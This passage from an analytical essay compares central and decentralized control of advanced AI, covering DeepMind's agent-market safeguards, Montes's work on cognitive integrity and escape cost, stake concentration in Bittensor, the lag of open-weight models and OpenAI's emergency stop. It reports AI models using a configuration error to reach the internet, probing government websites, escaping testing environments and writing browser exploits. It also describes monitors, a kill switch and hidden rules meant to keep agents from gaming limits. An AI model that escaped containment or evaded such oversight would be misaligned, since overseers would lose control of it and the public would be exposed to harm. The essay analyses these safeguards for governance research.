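The researchers hope these layers will fail in different ways, so that one catches what another misses. They acknowledge that many of the measures still need to be developed and report no trial of the whole system.

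SingularityNET already uses some of the same tools, including a ledger and deposits in escrow. But Tomašev and colleagues also want a central directory that links every agent to its legal owner, controlled gateways to the internet and the power to halt almost the whole market. They would hide some of the monitoring rules from participants, so that agents can't learn to stay just below the limits. Goertzel's open network is very different. He told Shapira that OmegaClaw was interesting partly because it was on the internet, and that a similar but isolated system was less interesting.

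The DeepMind researchers see a danger in their own proposal, because someone has to run the directory and the emergency stop. Too much centralization would invite powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself to capture these controls, and whoever did so could disable them or use them as weapons. This risk supports Goertzel's warning about central power, but the proposal also suggests that a safe market needs some central enforcement.

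Tomašev and colleagues offer some support for Montes and Goertzel's case. They think a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate transactions they can see rather than try to decode one system's hidden reasoning. This is a reason to prefer many agents, but not necessarily many owners, since a company that ran all the agents itself could keep the same records of their transactions.

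### What Montes wrote in 2026

Montes has since turned to whether the people in charge can still think clearly, a question that applies to companies, governments and open networks alike. In *The First Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Montes (2026) argues that asking whether an AI system is aligned isn't enough, because the people and institutions that set its goals and judge the evidence also need cognitive integrity, which includes being able to challenge what they are told.

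For example, a regulator might rely on an AI-written summary of a thousand pages of safety tests. Montes would ask whether the regulator's staff can dispute the summary, reconstruct how the AI reached it and fit it into their own judgment. If they can't, the AI is in effect making the decisions that the regulator signs.

He then compares central arrangements with federated ones, in which members keep their own systems but cooperate. Suppose five countries are assessing a new AI model. If one central office does the assessment for all of them, the countries can act quickly and consistently, but a single mistake misleads all five. If each country does its own assessment, a mistake in one need not spread, and a company that captures one regulator hasn't captured the others. But if their records are incompatible, the countries may reach five verdicts with no way to tell which is right.

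Montes concludes that the "architecture label" matters less than whether an arrangement keeps people in touch with reality, able to trace information and able to recover after a major change. He recommends what he calls cognitive rails, such as audit trails, portable records and protected channels for dissent. Hastings-Woodhouse's central project would have some of these, since staff could challenge decisions without fear of retaliation. An open ledger could provide others. By Montes's standard, a token network would do badly if its members voted on upgrades after reading AI summaries they could not check.

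Montes's *Path-Sensitive AGI Alignment* (2026), which appeared two weeks later, also considers how systems develop over time. Montes argues that two systems can arrive at similar behaviour by different paths, and that one path may leave people much less able to correct a later mistake. The paths may differ in how reversible they are, how much institutions have come to depend on the system and how well people can still judge it. Researchers often judge alignment only by how a system behaves now, which can miss these differences.

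One of his terms for this is "escape cost", which is roughly what it would take to leave a path that has turned out badly. Two hospitals might use the same AI, with the same accuracy, to decide which patients to see first. The first has kept its nurses in practice and its records in a standard format, so it could go back to the old method in a week. The second has dismissed the nurses and stored its records in a format that only the AI's supplier can read, so it would need a year. A test of the AI today would give both hospitals the same score, but the second has a far higher escape cost.

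Decentralization could raise or lower this cost. On an open network, the second hospital could take its records to another provider. But if the whole network became dangerous, there would be no owner to switch it off. Montes provides definitions for analysing such cases but no measurements, and he says he has no calibrated model of real AGI systems.

In 2019, Montes and Goertzel claimed that decentralizing AI would greatly help it develop into AGI that benefits humanity. In 2026, Montes treats the benefits of federation as conditional and credits central control with coherence and speed. His emphasis has changed substantially, but he hasn't renounced the earlier claim. A federation of regulators or companies also differs from a market without an owner, so his comparison doesn't directly test the 2019 proposal. In his April preprint, he draws on two of Goertzel's recent papers about how early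 choices can close off better futures, but he doesn't mention the 2019 article.

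## What existing AI networks and laboratories show

Nobody has built the AGI network that Montes and Goertzel describe, so the evidence comes from systems that fall well short of it: token networks for narrow AI tasks, models that anyone can download, and the controls inside one large laboratory. The evidence is also observational, so differences between projects with and without an owner may have causes other than ownership.

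### Who holds the power in Bittensor

Bittensor was the largest decentralized AI project by the market value of its tokens, about $2.1 billion, when Lui and Sun (2025) studied its ledger in *Bittensor Protocol*. Like SingularityNET, it is an open market for AI work, but it pays contributors in newly created tokens. It is divided into "subnets", each a market for one kind of task, such as translation. In a translation subnet, miners would produce the translations and validators would score them. Miners share 41% of a subnet's new tokens, validators share another 41%, and the subnet's creator receives the remaining 18%.

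In Bittensor, a validator's opinion counts in proportion to its stake, the tokens locked up behind it. Suppose three validators judge one miner. The first has 60% of the stake and gives a score of 2 out of 10, while the others, with 25% and 15%, give 9 and 8. Bittensor takes the highest score supported by validators with at least half the stake, which here is 2, and lowers every higher score to match. This stops a minority from inflating a friend's score. But whoever controls most of the stake can hold down anyone's pay, and validators who keep giving higher scores than the majority earn less.

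Lui and Sun counted how many wallets, or ledger accounts, it takes to form such a majority. They used 6.66 million daily records of 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In over half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority.

In a subnet with 2,000 wallets and the median level of concentration, the richest twenty would hold 90% of the stake. If those twenty held equal amounts, each would have 4.5%, and twelve of them would together hold a majority of 54%. If their holdings were unequal, fewer than twelve could hold a majority.

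The total of 2,000 may be misleading. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) describes subnets as having at most 256 participants. If that limit also applied earlier, a subnet with thousands of wallets must include many that had already left, which would make the richest 1% look more dominant than they were on any given day. In Lui and Sun's daily snapshots, however, it still typically took only 1–2% of wallets to reach a majority, or about three to five wallets in a full subnet of 256.

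Rewards followed stake more closely than performance. For miners, the correlation between stake and reward was between 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 would mean that the two rise in perfect proportion. The correlation between a miner's performance score and its reward was only 0.1 to 0.3. This is a poor result for a market meant to reward good AI, although the performance score is an imperfect guide to quality because it measures how far validators agree about a miner.

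It also resembles the compounding of wealth that Goertzel took from Molander, since people who earn tokens can stake them and earn more. But a link between stake and reward doesn't prove that large holders' share is growing. If every holder earned 10% on their stake, each one's share of the total would stay the same.

Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. Lui and Sun used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares and equals 1 when one holder has everything. It levelled off near 0.08 in subnets more than six months old, which is what twelve or thirteen equal holders would produce. This suggests that time and growth reduce concentration, though only up to a point. However, the comparison covers only active subnets, and if the most concentrated ones tended to fail early, the older ones would look less concentrated for that reason alone.

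The figures describe wallets rather than people, which could bias them either way. One person can own many wallets, which would make control look more widely spread than it is. A validator can also hold stake delegated by many smaller investors, so ownership may be less concentrated than voting power. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, so they have a commercial interest in how Bittensor looks. But their data come from a public ledger, so others can check the results.

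One proposal is to cap each wallet's voting stake at the 88th percentile. In simulations, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. A large holder might get around the cap by dividing tokens among many wallets, so the cap would work better if the network could tell which wallets belonged to the same person.

The day after the data end, Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among its subnets. Until then, its 64 largest validators had decided the split. Now each subnet has its own token, which people buy in an automated market, and subnets that attract more money receive more of the new supply. Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, counted 128 subnets in March 2026 and estimated that the network was paying out about $1.2 million a day.

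The new system took a decision away from a committee but still gives the most influence to people with the most money to invest. Maymin calls the result a "reinforcing feedback loop". He also found that small subnets have an advantage, because the same investment raises their token prices more. Adding ten units of the network's main token to a pool of 1,000 raises the price of the subnet's token by about 2%, compared with 0.2% for a pool of 10,000. But he studied investors' returns, and his results don't show whether a few wallets still hold most of the stake. Lui and Sun call measuring the effects of the change "a pressing empirical task".

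### SingularityNET's own record

There seem to be no independent figures of this kind for SingularityNET, the network Montes and Goertzel proposed as a model. Such figures would include how many of its services have regular customers, how much those customers spend, and how few token holders could decide a vote.

Its design makes usage hard for outsiders to measure. Customers send signed promises of payment off the ledger, so the ledger records deposits and withdrawals but not individual calls. One withdrawal could be for a single expensive job or a thousand cheap ones. Outsiders could add up the money providers collected, but would need the providers' own records to learn what work it paid for.

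*A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* found in 2024 that no decentralized AI network had wide adoption. There were too few successful networks to compare, so the review compared published designs instead. Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based AI, say that industry has widely adopted such systems. They are referring to projects such as Bittensor and FLock.io, where several of them work. Both claims can be true if many companies are building these networks but few customers depend on them.

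The record on governance consists mostly of plans, such as the promised democratic cooperative. Lui and colleagues count a system as decentralized AI if it meets "some or all" of their criteria, which cover whether data stay with the people who contribute them, whether computers communicate without a central server, who owns the models, whether rewards depend on a central authority, and who governs. A project can therefore qualify while a foundation still makes its main decisions.

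In 2024, SingularityNET, the AI agent company Fetch.ai and the data marketplace Ocean Protocol began merging their tokens under the ASI Alliance. Ocean reportedly left in October 2025. A merger like this can dilute the influence of ordinary holders. If three equal communities pool their votes, each has a third of the votes on decisions for all three, including those it used to make alone.

Ocean's departure suggests that an alliance has one advantage over a company, because a dissatisfied member can leave. But it also suggests that a few organizations that could join or withdraw made the important decisions, whatever votes their token holders took.

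The technology for AGI is at an even earlier stage. ASI Chain is unfinished, so no one can yet test Goertzel's claims about safety on a working network. SingularityNET's history shows that people can set up an open market for AI services, but it provides almost no evidence about whether such a market leads to AGI or to a fairer distribution of power.

### Can a few companies keep AGI to themselves?

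Goertzel argues that secrecy will eventually fail because knowledge leaks. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are a partial test of this claim. If they stay close behind the best private models, a few owners can't keep a new ability to themselves for long.

Open AI models are now only months behind closed ones. In 2023, closed models led by a very large margin on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Open models kept pace for nearly a year after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, until new closed models pulled ahead in 2026. The research group Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests.

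Epoch's figure may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. The comparisons also leave out models that companies haven't released. OpenAI has held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until they met its safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

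Even so, the evidence supports Goertzel's doubts about secrecy. If the lag stays the same, the first company to build AGI might have less than a year before anyone could download something similar. Defenders would still have some time, but much less than they would need to rebuild their institutions. The lag could also change. A system that improves itself might gain far more in six months than today's models do, and the companies behind the open models could stop publishing them.

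That last possibility shows why releasing a model's weights does not make its development decentralized. Tunguz lists the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the makers of the main open models expected in the summer of 2026. Each company decides what data to use, how to train its model and whether to release it. People who download a model can change their own copies, but they have no vote on the next version.

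Developers of open models face more competition than makers of closed ones. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models and describes the open field as far more crowded. Newcomers can also take part. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, a survey of early 2026 releases, the technology writer Raschka (2026) included a 400-billion-parameter model from Arcee AI, an American start-up he had barely heard of. But Interconnects also calls the adoption of open models "brutally concentrated", so users may still depend on a few companies.

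Hardware limits access too. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, just loading the model requires 2.8 terabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what a good laptop has. Anyone may download it, but most people would have to rent a company's computers to run it, whereas Goertzel hopes for AGI that runs on scattered phones and laptops.

Wider access also creates risks that Goertzel's immune system comparison does not account for. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page carried a report that the AI model GLM 5.3 had written working attacks on the Firefox browser. The model identified each security hole by studying a fix that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. Goertzel expects an open network to be safer because its members would quickly share repairs, but in this case sharing repairs before everyone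 had installed them helped the attacker.

### Who can stop the system

A model's maker can't recall copies that people have downloaded, but a company can switch off a model it keeps on its own computers. OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how useful that ability is.

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. EconoTimes reports that monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI investigated and fixed the error before resuming.

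OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access and tests the barriers by having teams of its own models try to escape. If one gets through, the monitoring system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt the job. If Control Room fails, the most capable models also stop, so they don't run unsupervised.

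The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order, which a person or system must first give. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports that an earlier alert at OpenAI did not lead to the expected stop. Even a working central switch can therefore fail to stop an AI because of the people and procedures around it.

It would be hard to do the same on a network without an owner. On Bittensor, for example, validators could agree to give a dangerous miner a score of zero. But the ledger processes scores only once every 360 blocks, or 72 minutes at 12 seconds per block, so the miner might keep earning for up to that long. The miner could also keep running the AI without pay, because it runs on the miner's own computer.

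A group with most of the stake could go further and stall the ledger. Lui and Sun treat this as an attack, but it might be useful in an emergency. It would stop payments and new records for everyone on the network, including harmless participants, but it wouldn't switch off anyone's computer.

In the subnet with 2,000 wallets, twelve or fewer holders could impose a stop, but they could also seize control. If Lui and Sun's cap works, about 400 would have to agree. That would make a takeover much harder, but it would also make it harder to stop the subnet within an hour, let alone 35 seconds.

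A network could instead give a small elected committee an emergency key, or copy Control Room's design and write software that runs only while it keeps receiving an all-clear signal. Either could be fast, but the committee would in effect be a central authority, and people running open-source software could delete the check. These measures would work best on participants who already wanted to cooperate.

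Central control has its own weakness because the operator decides when to use it. During the September pause, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident" in its additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). OpenAI therefore judged its own readiness. It also decides which incidents to disclose, and its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

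Outsiders knew little about the pause while it was happening. Condon reported that the decision to pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI said in November that the pause had begun five days earlier because of the research model's internet access. The two accounts may describe different parts of the same events, but the public had no independent way to check.

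The US government wasn't eager to step in either. Condon quotes President Trump as saying that the country was ahead of China and so would not be "putting on brakes". A company under pressure to keep up could decide that the next incident doesn't justify a pause, and its 35-second switch would then make no difference.

An identifiable owner can at least be held responsible. In November, EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, and was asking a court to order safeguards. If a judge grants the order, OpenAI will be able to carry it out. To stop a network without an owner, a court would have to find the people running it, possibly in dozens of countries, and persuade or compel enough of them to switch off their machines.
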